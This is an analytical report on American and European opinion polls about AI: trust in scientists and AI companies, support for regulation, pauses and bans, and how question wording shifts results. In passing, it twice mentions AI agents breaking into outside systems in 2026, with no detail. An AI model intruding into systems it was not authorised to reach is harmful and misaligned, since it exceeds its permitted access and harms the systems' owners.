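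The University of Wisconsin's latest figure on trust shows that about 51% of respondents agreed that scientists act in the best interests of the public. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Public Engagement with Scientists* (Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) combined three surveys from September and October 2025, on AI, human gene editing and lab-grown brain tissue, with 7,066 respondents in all. The statement was about scientists of every kind, so the figure can be relevant to who people think would do harm with AI but does not answer that question. Eom and colleagues, who used only the AI survey, reported partisan differences in trust in scientists but gave no separate percentage for those who work on AI.

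### Companies and the people who run them

Americans judge the heads of AI companies more harshly than they judge AI scientists. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 74% had little or no trust in the company heads, including 45% who had none, while 3% had a lot.

Some of this is distrust of business in general. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about "business leaders" in February 2025, without mentioning AI, 69% had little or no trust in them to act in the best interest of people like the respondent, up 6 points from a year earlier. Quinnipiac used a different scale and sample, so the 5-point gap between its 74% and Annenberg's 69% doesn't measure how much distrust AI adds. But the Annenberg result suggests that the heads of AI companies had little public trust to begin with.

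People can also distrust an executive for reasons other than recklessness, such as wealth or politics. Pew asked more directly about responsibility. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, reported that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024, two years before Quinnipiac's poll.

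Pew put the same question to 1,013 AI experts, drawn from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, and 55% of them also lacked confidence in the companies. Experts at universities were as doubtful as the public, at 60%, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Familiarity with the technology evidently does not remove the doubt. Experts in industry may be less doubtful because they know their employers better or because they have more reason to defend them.

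### Whether knowledge makes scientists dangerous

Interviewers for the European Commission surveyed people across the European Union in September and October 2024. According to Eurobarometer's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025), 52% agreed that "because of their knowledge, scientists have a power that makes them dangerous", and 23% disagreed.

Agreement was 6 points higher than in 2021, when it was 46%. The pandemic had forced Eurobarometer to change its interviewing method that year, completely in ten EU countries and partly in five more, which may explain part of the rise. The 2021 survey also predates ChatGPT, so a large share of Europeans already thought scientists' knowledge was dangerous before most of them had used a chatbot.

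Many people who called scientists dangerous still thought well of them. In the same survey, 71% said that "reliable" describes scientists well, 63% said "honest" does, and 19% said "immoral" does. Since 52% called scientists dangerous, at least 23% of Europeans must think scientists are both dangerous and reliable. *The Immoral Landscape?*, a 2016 paper reporting a series of psychology experiments, found a similar combination. Participants believed that scientists put knowledge ahead of morality and saw them as potentially more dangerous than ordinary people, but did not dislike them or consider them bad.

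In response to another Eurobarometer question, half of Europeans agreed that people can no longer trust scientists to tell the truth about controversial issues because they depend more and more on funds from industry, and 21% disagreed. When asked who is best qualified to explain how new technology affects society, 57% of Europeans chose scientists at universities or government-funded organisations, and 39% chose scientists in industry.

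US surveys have long included a milder statement, "Science makes our way of life change too fast." Most Americans disagreed with it from 1983 to 2012, but in 2016, 52% agreed and 47% disagreed, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Perceptions of Science in America*. The academy warns that people's tendency to agree with survey statements may inflate agreement. In Europe, 63% agreed with a similar statement in 2024.

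Other American evidence shows little sign that fear of science is growing. NCSES, the US government's centre for science statistics, notes that clear majorities thought the benefits of scientific research outweighed its harmful results in every period from 1979 to 2018. *Americans' Evolving Views on Science* (NORC, 2025) reported that trust in scientists and comfort with the pace of innovation both appeared to be growing. None of these questions mentions AI, so the answers give context for people's views of AI research but don't measure them.

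### What AI researchers worry about

The public and scientists worry about some of the same things, as might be expected if people learned their fears from scientists. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a survey of 4,260 researchers worldwide, run from University College London in June and July 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories.

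Like the Americans in Quinnipiac's poll two years later, the researchers worried more about what people would do with AI than about what it would do by itself. Nearly a quarter of their answers concerned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. About 9% mentioned misinformation, 7% jobs and 3% existential risk. Another 4% concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI will act in line with human values and stay under human control. At most 12% of answers were about software beyond human control, counting the last two categories along with advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment. The true share is probably lower, because one answer could fall into several categories.

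The 3% does not mean that the other 97% of researchers dismiss the danger of extinction, because each could name only one greatest worry. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe might still write "misinformation" because it is already happening. An earlier survey, of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, asked for the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide how uncertain and varied their views are. That criticism is fair, but their own question does not measure how large researchers think the risk is.

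The survey invited 99,516 people who had written online research papers, but only about 4% of them gave answers that were included in the analysis. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. More than three-quarters worked at universities or research organisations, so few of the answers reflect the views of the companies building the largest models. The survey also took place before the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026.

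Blaming misuse is convenient for researchers because it puts the fault on somebody else. O'Donovan and colleagues also noticed this, and were surprised that two-thirds of the same researchers wanted the creators of AI systems to be held accountable for what those systems do.

Researchers are more positive than the public about AI's benefits, but the two groups worry about many of the same harms. In the London survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Both groups chose the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Pew found a similar pattern in the United States, where 56% of experts but 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Similar shares of experts (70%) and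 the public (66%) were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Job losses were an exception, with 56% of the public highly concerned but only 25% of experts.

Pew's experts and the London researchers were both self-selected, and neither survey was weighted to represent the whole field. Still, in both surveys, people who work on AI stood out mainly for their enthusiasm rather than for ignorance of the risks.

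### From fear of AI to fear of scientists

People who fear AI do not necessarily fear the scientists who make it. In Eom and colleagues' Wisconsin survey of October 2025, about 70% of adults agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 61% supported research that involves AI. At least three in ten must therefore have expected harm and supported the research anyway.

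A sizeable minority of people object to creating AI at all. In the same survey, 29% agreed that humanity should not have the power to create it, and 46% disagreed. About 27% thought it wrong to create AI regardless of the benefits. Far more people, 70%, expected harm. Respondents did not clearly single out AI as a field for the public to restrain. Mackey and colleagues asked whether engaging with the public helps scientists identify research that should stop because it crosses moral boundaries, and 53% agreed when the question was about AI, compared with 51% for lab-grown brain tissue and 49% for gene editing.

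Americans trust AI scientists much less than other scientists, but the reason may be who employs them. Annenberg did not specify whether the "scientists working on artificial intelligence" in its question worked at a university or a company, and by 2024 the best-known AI systems came from companies. The public's distrust of business leaders and Europeans' preference for university scientists over industrial ones both suggest that the employer matters. A pollster could test this by describing the same researcher to some respondents as a professor and to others as a company employee.

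Annenberg's latest published ratings of AI scientists appear to be from February 2025, before AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026. They therefore can't show whether the public blamed researchers, companies, the software or nobody in particular for the break-ins.

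## Support for regulating AI developers

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want AI regulated, though they disagree about who would be to blame if it did serious harm. It is harder to tell what kind of regulation they want, because "support for regulation" covers at least five different views. People may want more regulation in general, without particular rules in mind. They may want the law to require specific things of developers, such as testing a model for safety before releasing it. They may want a new government agency, or a licence that companies would need to build or sell advanced AI. Some want developers to slow down or pause, and some want to ban certain kinds of AI.

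A person may support safety tests but oppose a pause, or support a pause but distrust any new agency, so a poll on one of these measures is weak evidence of opinion on the others. Most of the evidence on how opinion differs across these measures comes from the United States.

### More regulation in general

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. Most frequent users of AI (62%) and most people who said they love it (57%) also wanted more regulation.

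Support for more regulation has probably grown. Navigator's figure was 60% in December 2025. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Chance alone could just about explain that 5-point rise, but a real increase is more likely because both pollsters found a rise.

Navigator's 66% is lower than Quinnipiac's 74% and the 75% who told YouGov in April that they wanted more regulation. The questions differ, so these figures do not show that support fell during 2026. Quinnipiac asked whether the government was doing enough, "or not". Someone who thinks the current rules are adequate but badly enforced could answer "not" without wanting new ones. The questions also were not specifically about developers. Someone who only wants penalties for people who make deepfakes could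 say they want more regulation of AI.

Quinnipiac's September question about "guardrails" was broader still. In that poll, 91% thought it very important (74%) or somewhat important (17%) for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems. Almost anyone who thinks AI carries some risk could agree, including people who are content with existing rules.

In the same week, AP-NORC asked how important several aims on AI were for the government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said this of protecting workers, while about half said it of promoting innovation and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. Respondents could call every aim important, so the gap of roughly 30 points between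 human control and innovation is more informative than the 8 in 10 alone. Someone who wants AI kept under human control may still have no view on which law would achieve it.

### Specific duties for developers

Support is also very high when pollsters ask about specific requirements. In September, 86% of adults in the Quinnipiac University Poll supported requiring companies that develop AI to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. When the survey firm Verasight polled 1,690 adults two months earlier, 89% thought companies should have to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share wanted independent reviewers to examine those systems before deployment (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026).

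For its *National AI Toplines* (2025), the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress instead had 2,257 likely voters choose between two positions. Of these voters, 86% thought the law should require developers of advanced AI to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models, and 7% would let developers decide for themselves whether a model was safe enough. People's tendency to agree with statements can't explain this result, but the alternative was unattractive because it meant trusting companies to judge their own products.

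The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, found somewhat less support in its June 2026 poll of likely voters. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) lists eight questions on federal oversight of advanced AI, with support ranging from 59% to 78%. On the question with the highest support, 78% chose mandatory safety measures and 8% chose no regulation. The description of the mandatory measures mentioned preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control, aims few people would oppose. The institute's *New Polling* also reports 81% support for guardrails both in states with competitive Senate races and in toss-up House districts.

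Voters in the June poll also preferred a required government safety review to a voluntary one, by 65% to 22%. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that in late September, President Trump and technology executives agreed on voluntary measures instead, including third-party safety assessments. The June poll came before that agreement, and some voters who preferred a legal requirement might still think a voluntary arrangement better than nothing.

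### A new agency or a licence

Fewer recent polls cover who would enforce such duties. Navigator asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, and 33% included a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It came second to independent experts outside government and industry, whom 48% picked. The other 67% do not necessarily oppose a new agency, because they could pick only three entities and the question was about trust rather than whether Congress should create one.

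In AIPI's June poll, 64% supported a law to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation permanent, and 17% opposed it. The center is a government office that evaluates AI models for dangers such as cyberattacks. Without such a law, a future president could abolish it. The proposal would not give the center the power to license anyone.

A licensing agency's main power would be to refuse permission, and most people polled support that. In Verasight's poll, 80% wanted the federal government to have the authority to block a risky system. AIPI asked voters to choose between a formal review before release, which it compared to the review of new drugs, and oversight that relied mostly on companies' own tests. Of those voters, 68% chose the formal review and 20% chose the second option.

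The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the advocacy group behind the 2023 pause letter, got a similar result when it surveyed 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that almost three-quarters supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. Comparisons with medicine make an unfamiliar idea easier to grasp, but some of the support may reflect the public's approval of drug testing. None of these questions covered whether a small company or a university laboratory should need a licence, which is where the burden of licensing would be most visible.

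### Slowing down or pausing

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In AP-NORC's September poll, 64% said so and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share who thought it was moving too fast was almost the same in earlier polls, at 63% in February (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*) and 65% around the start of June (YouGov, 2026). In a Fox News poll, six in ten voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly (Bevan, 2026, *To AI or Not To AI?*).

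These polls differ more than they seem to. In Pew's poll, 16% were not sure, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's chose one of the three answers. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 65% for AP-NORC. Opinion could have softened between February and September, but it seems more likely that people with no firm view chose "about right" in AP-NORC's poll. That answer drew 27% in AP-NORC's poll and 19% in Pew's.

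A person can think AI is developing too fast without wanting anyone to slow it down. Quinnipiac's September poll asked more directly about action, giving respondents four options for what AI companies in the United States should do and asking which came closest to their own thinking. Of the respondents, 30% thought companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", 47% thought they should slow down, and 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer.

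In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% of respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop, 13 points more than the share who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The two pollsters interviewed people at almost exactly the same time, so news events can't account for the gap. One likely reason is that Quinnipiac linked the pace of development to safety. Someone who doesn't object to the current pace might still accept a slower one if it gave researchers time to check for danger.

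Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, so some of the 77% may have wanted them to slow down voluntarily rather than be forced to by the government. The figure therefore does not measure support for a law. Still, the preference for slowing over stopping appears to be real, since CBS News reached the same conclusion from its September poll.

FLI's survey found more support for stopping, with 64% in favour of an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. In the same survey, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed it. Respondents rated each approach separately, so they could support both, although a company can't follow both at once.

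Some respondents may simply have approved of most of what they read. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report of FLI's survey, groups respondents by their scores on a test of what AI can already do. Among the lowest scorers, heavy regulation and an immediate pause were the two most popular approaches, yet 39% also supported unrestricted development, far more than one would expect from a group that favored a pause.

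### Banning some kinds of AI

Only a minority of people want to rule out advanced AI for good. FLI asked respondents to choose one statement about how "superhuman AI", meaning systems far better than the best humans at virtually every mental task, should be developed. Thirty percent said it should never be developed, and another 34% said it should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. For "expert-level AI", which would match skilled professionals across a wide range of work, 17% chose "never" and 40% wanted proof of safety first.

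A conditional ban could become permanent if scientists never agree that superhuman AI is safe. The people who chose it may also have had different standards of proof in mind, from a successful round of tests to something like mathematical certainty. In its description, FLI had told them that moving from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or even weeks, which may have made caution seem more urgent. It had also said that supporters of superhuman AI expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks.

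FLI emphasised that only 5% wanted either expert-level or superhuman AI developed as quickly as possible, and it described them as the people who support the status quo. That definition is narrow, because leaving development to normal business processes, as with any other product, is arguably closer to what happens now. Bryson Gillette included people who preferred that approach, and counted 17% as "bought in" to expert-level AI and 16% to superhuman AI. On either count, those who accept current conditions are a small minority.

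People are much more willing to ban a particular use of AI. In a survey published in July 2026 by the Program for Public Consultation (2026), a research group at the University of Maryland, 79% of respondents wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning the development and use of AI-powered weapons that can fire without a direct human command. The treaty would affect almost no commercial AI, so this result is weak evidence about support for banning more powerful chatbots.

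### The same halt at 64% and 21%

In its June poll, AIPI asked about a "ban" that was really a pause. It would be illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until research had proved that they would be safe. FLI's immediate pause and the first of Quinnipiac's four options describe much the same policy. Support for it ranged from 21% to 64%.

| Poll | What respondents could choose instead | Support for a halt |
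|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Nothing; they rated the pause by itself | 64% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | No regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slowing down, or one of two other options | 30% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Mandatory safety and security measures | 21% |

The two AIPI results are the most useful because the same voters answered both questions, which described the ban in almost identical terms. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66% to 21%. At least 29% of voters must therefore have chosen the ban over no regulation and safety measures over the ban.

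AIPI found the same thing when it asked about data centres, the large buildings of computers used to train and run AI. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred a ban on new data centres in their own community. That fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails. AIPI concluded that voters object to AI without rules more than to AI itself. That is a fair reading, though the guardrails also included job protections such as retraining, which may have won over some people who worry more about work than safety.

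Campaigners could mislead people by quoting either AIPI result on its own, even accurately. Voters backed a ban by 63% to 17% on one question, but most of the same voters preferred something milder.

### Stricter measures and their costs

Support generally falls as measures become stricter, though it tends to stay above half until the proposal is for companies to stop altogether. In Verasight's poll, 89% wanted independent reviews and 80% wanted the federal government to have the power to block risky systems. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported safety standards, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, and 30% wanted them to stop. Within each poll, the same sample answered all the questions, so differences between pollsters can't explain the decline. However, part of the drop from 77% to 30% occurred because respondents who chose slowing down could not also choose stopping.

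AIPI found the opposite pattern. Existing arrangements under which government experts test models before release had 59% support, a more formal safety review had 65%, and a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems had 71%. The bill was the most popular even though it would impose the firmest legal duty. It was also the only one of the three under which companies would do the testing themselves, so people may object less to binding rules than to officials handling the technology. Question order might also have contributed. If voters saw the questions in the order AIPI published them, they were asked about government experts before reading three statements about keeping control of AI, and about the bill afterwards.

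Voters' agreement with those three statements may also reveal little about which policies they prefer. For example, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it, but at least 48% of the sample must have both agreed with this and chosen safety measures over a ban on more powerful systems. The two positions are compatible, because a system could be more powerful than today's without being smarter than a human. Treating the 82% as support for halting development would greatly overstate how many of these voters preferred that when they had a choice.

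It is harder to say how much support falls when people hear objections to regulation. AIPI found 71% support for the bill on safety tests after presenting both sides' arguments, including the objection that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Demand Progress found 86% support for national safety standards without mentioning any objections. The 15-point difference can't be treated as the effect of hearing the objections, because AIPI asked whether people supported or opposed a bill, while Demand Progress asked them to choose between two positions, and the polls were about seven months apart. Measuring that effect would require a split-sample experiment, in which only a random half of respondents saw the objections.

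Quinnipiac did mention a drawback when it asked about independent standards "even if it slows down AI development". But three-quarters of respondents said in the same poll that companies should slow down or stop, so the clause may have made the standards more attractive to them. A harder test would name something people don't want to give up, such as cheaper services or earlier treatments for disease. In Navigator's October poll, half of Americans chose AI's potential impact on health and science as one of the two things that made them most hopeful about it.

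Opponents of regulation most often argue that it would mean losing ground to China. Claims Journal reported that 81% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll thought safety should come before innovation, and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. Respondents could agree with both statements, but a Fox News poll in December 2025 made voters choose between the two priorities. Eight in ten favoured careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*).

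The argument about China may persuade more voters when the proposal involves foreign governments. AIPI asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards, and included the objection that China would carry on without restrictions. Support was 55%, lower than for any of the domestic reviews and tests in the same poll, and 26% were opposed. The question mentioned China, foreign influence over American companies and an international agreement, any of which may have put voters off.

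### Distrust of those who would write the rules

Many people who want AI regulated have little faith in the government that would regulate it. In the Fox News poll that Bevan reported in February 2026, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to "properly regulate AI technology". In AP-NORC's September poll, 31% of adults approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on the issue, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

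Voters may lack confidence in the government because they expect it to restrict a useful technology too much or because they expect it to give in to the industry. The Fox News question does not separate these reasons, but Quinnipiac found that 74% thought the government was doing too little, which suggests that the second is more common. People who think the government is failing to regulate AI have reason both to lack confidence in it and to want more regulation.

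In a Demand Progress poll, 70% of likely voters said they did not trust the technology companies developing AI to give safety enough priority, while 12% said they did. About 78% thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, and 6% thought they had too little. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of respondents thought AI companies and developers were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, although 71% also thought they were doing so to make scientific and medical advances.

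That distrust extends to rules that companies help write. In Verasight's poll, 43% said that regulations drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said mainly to protect the public. When AIPI asked voters whether the federal government or AI companies should lead on safety standards, they chose the government by 62% to 24%. The government was the only alternative to the companies in that question, so a majority could choose it and still doubt its competence.

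When polls offer options besides government and AI companies, people tend to prefer those. Independent experts came first in Navigator's October poll. In FLI's survey, international scientific organisations narrowly beat national regulatory agencies as the body that should decide how to develop advanced AI, and the companies came fourth. The word "scientific" may matter, because only 21% in Navigator's poll picked an international organisation "such as one run by the United Nations", the same share as picked AI companies.

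Independent experts can set standards and examine models, but they have no power to fine a company or block a release, so somebody with legal authority would have to act on their findings. Quinnipiac's proposal for independent standards didn't specify who would enforce them, which may partly explain why it was so popular. In Navigator's poll, 17% of respondents trusted nobody on the list to regulate AI.

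### AI compared with business in general

Americans might want AI regulated simply because they want most industries regulated. Demand Progress tested this in November 2025 by asking likely voters whether they were more worried that the US government would regulate AI too much or not enough, and asking the same voters the same question about business in general.

| More worried that the government will regulate | AI | Business in general |
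|---|---|---|
| Not enough | 68% | 44% |
| Too much | 21% | 45% |
| Not sure | 11% | 11% |

The voters' support for regulating AI clearly reflects more than a general preference for regulation. They were evenly divided on whether they feared too much or too little regulation of business in general, but more than three times as many feared too little regulation of AI as feared too much. At least 13% must have feared both too much regulation of business and too little of AI, and the true share is probably much higher. The difference between AI and business was largest among Republicans, of whom 62% feared too little regulation of AI but only 25% feared too little regulation of business.

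The survey's design may have contributed to the 24-point gap, though such effects are usually too small to explain all of it. The published questionnaire lists "not enough" first for AI but "too much" first for business. If all respondents saw the answers in that order, those inclined to pick the first answer would have widened the gap on both questions. The AI question also immediately followed two about whether people trusted technology companies and whether those companies had too much influence.

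The remaining difference may also reflect how much regulation already exists. Businesses operate under many federal rules, on matters from pollution to workplace safety, while there were few federal laws specifically for AI in late 2025. A voter who wanted the same amount of regulation for both could reasonably fear too much for business and too little for AI. "Business" is also a broad category that includes corner shops, and people who dislike regulation in general may still want strict rules for particular products.

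The poll therefore shows that Americans treat AI differently from business as a whole, but it doesn't show whether they treat it differently from other powerful technologies. Pollsters could find out by asking the same question about medicines, nuclear power or social media, which people may also think the government should watch closely.

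## How question wording changes the answers

YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026) asked 1,116 adult citizens in March 2026 to each rate a random 25 of 45 industries. Of those who rated AI, 79% wanted it more regulated, compared with 69% for social media and 65% for pharmaceuticals. AI also had the largest share who wanted "much more" regulation, at 59%.

Two weeks later, YouGov asked about AI alone, with nearly the same answer options, and 75% wanted more regulation, including 48% who wanted much more. About 620 people rated AI in March, so the 4-point gap in the total could be chance, but the 11-point gap in "much more" is too large to be chance. Seeing AI listed with long-regulated industries such as tobacco may have made it seem unusually unregulated. But the two polls also had different respondents, dates and earlier questions, which could also explain the gap.

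Most of the effects that people attribute to wording in polls on AI are inferred from comparing separate polls, which can also differ in other ways. A split-sample experiment avoids this problem because, apart from chance, the groups differ only in what they read. Few pollsters have run such experiments on AI.

### Arguments before the question

YouGov ran one of the clearest experiments on question wording in April 2023. It asked about the six-month pause in AI development that technology leaders had just called for in an open letter, and roughly a third of the 1,000 respondents answered each version of the question.

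| What respondents read before the question | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | 57% | 22% |
| The letter and its warning of "profound risks" | 61% | 19% |
| The letter, plus critics who said it overstated the risks and threatened useful research | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. The gaps are certainly no larger than chance would produce. For two groups of 333 people with support near 59%, the margin of error for the difference is

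1.96 × √(2 × 0.59 × 0.41 / 333) = 0.075

or 7.5 percentage points, and weighting would widen it. The largest gap was 4 points.

However, an experiment this small could easily miss a real effect. The 4-point gap had a margin of error of 7.5 points, so the letter could have lowered support by 3 points or raised it by 11. YouGov would have needed almost 1,200 people for each version to show that a 4-point gap was more than chance. The experiment does show that the supporters' argument didn't create the majority for a pause, because 57% of those who read no argument supported one.

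Support for a pause differed more between two YouGov polls that used the same wording than among the three wordings in the second poll. In the first poll, of 20,810 adults, 69% supported a pause after reading about the letter. About a week later, 61% of those who read the same text in the second poll supported one. An 8-point difference would rarely occur by chance here. The first poll took place just after the letter came out, and for the second poll, YouGov changed the questions that came before this one.

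Rethink Priorities asked about a pause later that month and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Like YouGov's third version, its question gave both sides, but it presented them more evenly. It said "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where YouGov had said more than 1,000, and it attributed the opposing view to "other technology leaders" rather than to unnamed critics.

Rethink Priorities also let people say that they were neutral, which YouGov did not. This probably explains only part of why support was 9 points lower than the 60% in YouGov's balanced version, because the share who took no side was similar in both polls. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know, while about 20% in YouGov's were not sure. Among those who took a side, 67% supported a pause in Rethink Priorities' poll and 75% in YouGov's. The more even description and the different samples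 may each account for some of that difference.

Longer arguments can change people's answers. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 815 Americans answer questions about AI before and after reading several pages about it. Of these, 97 read articles on catastrophic risks, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons, and their views changed substantially. Some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but a poll with a long, one-sided preamble would have the same problem.

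Arguments in favour of AI can also change opinions. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans that randomly assigned messages about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation. People may have heard less about AI's environmental effects than they had about the open letter in April 2023, so a message could influence them more.

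### Earlier questions

YouGov also used its two polls of April 2023 to test whether earlier questions had inflated the share of people concerned about extinction. In the first poll, it asked about extinction after asking whether AI would become more intelligent than people and after a question about the pause that quoted the letter's warning. In the second, it dropped the intelligence question and moved the pause question after the one about extinction. It first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, then included AI in its list of nine threats. It did not ask people who had called extinction by AI impossible how concerned they were about it.

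Despite these changes, 46% were concerned in both polls, so the original questions probably didn't frighten a large share of respondents into saying they were concerned. But this is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide, because YouGov changed several things at once and their effects may have cancelled out. Removing the letter's warning could have lowered concern while the list of ways humanity might end raised it. People could also have changed their minds between the polls, and a sample of 1,000 is too small to detect a change of 2 or 3 points.

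The share who were *not* concerned rose from 40% to 47%, according to AI Impacts. That left about 7% without a clear answer, half as many as before. One likely reason is that 10% of the second sample said extinction by AI was impossible, and some of those people might have answered "not sure" if YouGov had asked them only about concern.

Poll results can also differ widely when the wording stays the same. In the summer of 2023, pollsters asked Americans in three polls about a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. AI Impacts lists 59% agreement in a Rethink Priorities poll and 55% in a YouGov poll, both in early June, and 70% in a poll YouGov conducted for AIPI in July. AIPI surveyed voters rather than all adults and also asked about many other dangers of AI. Either difference, or events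 in the seven weeks between the two YouGov polls, could have contributed to their 15-point gap.

Pollsters can reduce the influence of question order by varying it. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), for example, some people rated their confidence in the government before their confidence in companies, and others rated companies first. This keeps order effects from all pushing the result in the same direction, though it doesn't remove them. Pew also recorded which order each person saw, so researchers can measure the effects.

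### Agreeing with a statement or choosing an answer

In 2017, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 2,200 Americans whether AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, and 50% agreed while 31% disagreed. In the same poll, only 37% said that AI was unsafe. So at least 13% agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat without calling it unsafe, which is hard to explain unless some people agree with statements too readily.

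A year later, GovAI used a format that ruled out acquiescence. Each respondent considered five risks from a list of 15, one at a time, and estimated how likely each was to happen within ten years and how much damage it would do. GovAI's *Appendix B* describes the AI risk as consequences, intended or not, that cause "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment".

AI ranked near the bottom on both measures in GovAI's *Appendix C*. Its average likelihood was 45%, level with synthetic biology and below the other 13 risks. Its average impact was 2.29 on a scale from 0 to 4, and only a failure to address climate change scored lower. About 15% of respondents thought AI's impact would be catastrophic, compared with 38% for weapons of mass destruction.

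These results don't strictly contradict Morning Consult's. GovAI asked about harm within ten years, and the harm didn't have to threaten humanity's survival. Someone could expect AI to do little damage by 2028 and still consider it the greatest threat in the long run. But if half of Americans had really thought AI was the greatest threat to humanity, it would probably have scored higher in GovAI's survey.

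Rethink Priorities' 2023 question about the likeliest cause of extinction is a closer match for the 2017 statement. Asked to pick one of five causes, 4% chose AI. The "greatest" threat could mean something other than the likeliest, and the polls were six years apart, but neither seems enough to explain a fall from 50% to 4%. Rethink Priorities' respondents could choose AI only by rejecting nuclear war and climate change, which Morning Consult's respondents did not have to think about.

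An agree-or-disagree format doesn't always inflate support. When Rethink Priorities tested two wordings of a question about the extinction statement in June 2023, 59% agreed with the statement and 58% supported it. Acquiescence might have affected both results, since "support" is also an easy way to say yes, but there is no sign that the word "agree" added much.

Forcing a choice between two policies also makes little difference if people have already heard both sides. In June 2026, AIPI gave voters arguments for and against a formal safety review for advanced AI, then asked whether they supported one, and 65% did. It later asked the same voters to choose between a formal review and light-touch oversight, and 68% chose the review. But when given no opposing arguments, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. An off switch may be more popular than a review,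 so the gap of about 20 points can't be attributed to the question format.

In a forced choice, the alternative offered matters much more. The same AIPI poll found that support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory safety measures. The AI Policy Institute report mentions split-sample experiments, but the published questionnaire does not mark either question as going to only part of the sample. If all the voters answered both, the 42-point drop can't be due to differences between groups. The questionnaire lists the ban second when the alternative is no regulation and first when it is safety measures. People often favour the first option they see on a screen, so if anything the order probably made the drop smaller.

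AIPI's July 2023 poll shows a similar range without changing the direction of the question. According to AI Impacts, 82% of voters preferred going slowly to speeding up, after reading brief arguments, and 72% wanted to slow down rather than develop AI more quickly. But 62% agreed that it would be good if progress stopped or slowed significantly, and 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced research. A campaigner could cite any of these figures as the share of voters who want AI to slow down. The lower figures come from questions about larger changes, and only the question with the lowest figure mentioned the law.

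### Scales, middle options and "not sure"

The answer options in a poll can change how many people it counts as concerned. In the July 2023 poll, respondents could say they were extremely (24%), very (19%) or somewhat (33%) concerned about AI as a threat to the existence of the human race, or not concerned at all (18%). In total, 76% were concerned. Three months earlier, 46% had told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race.

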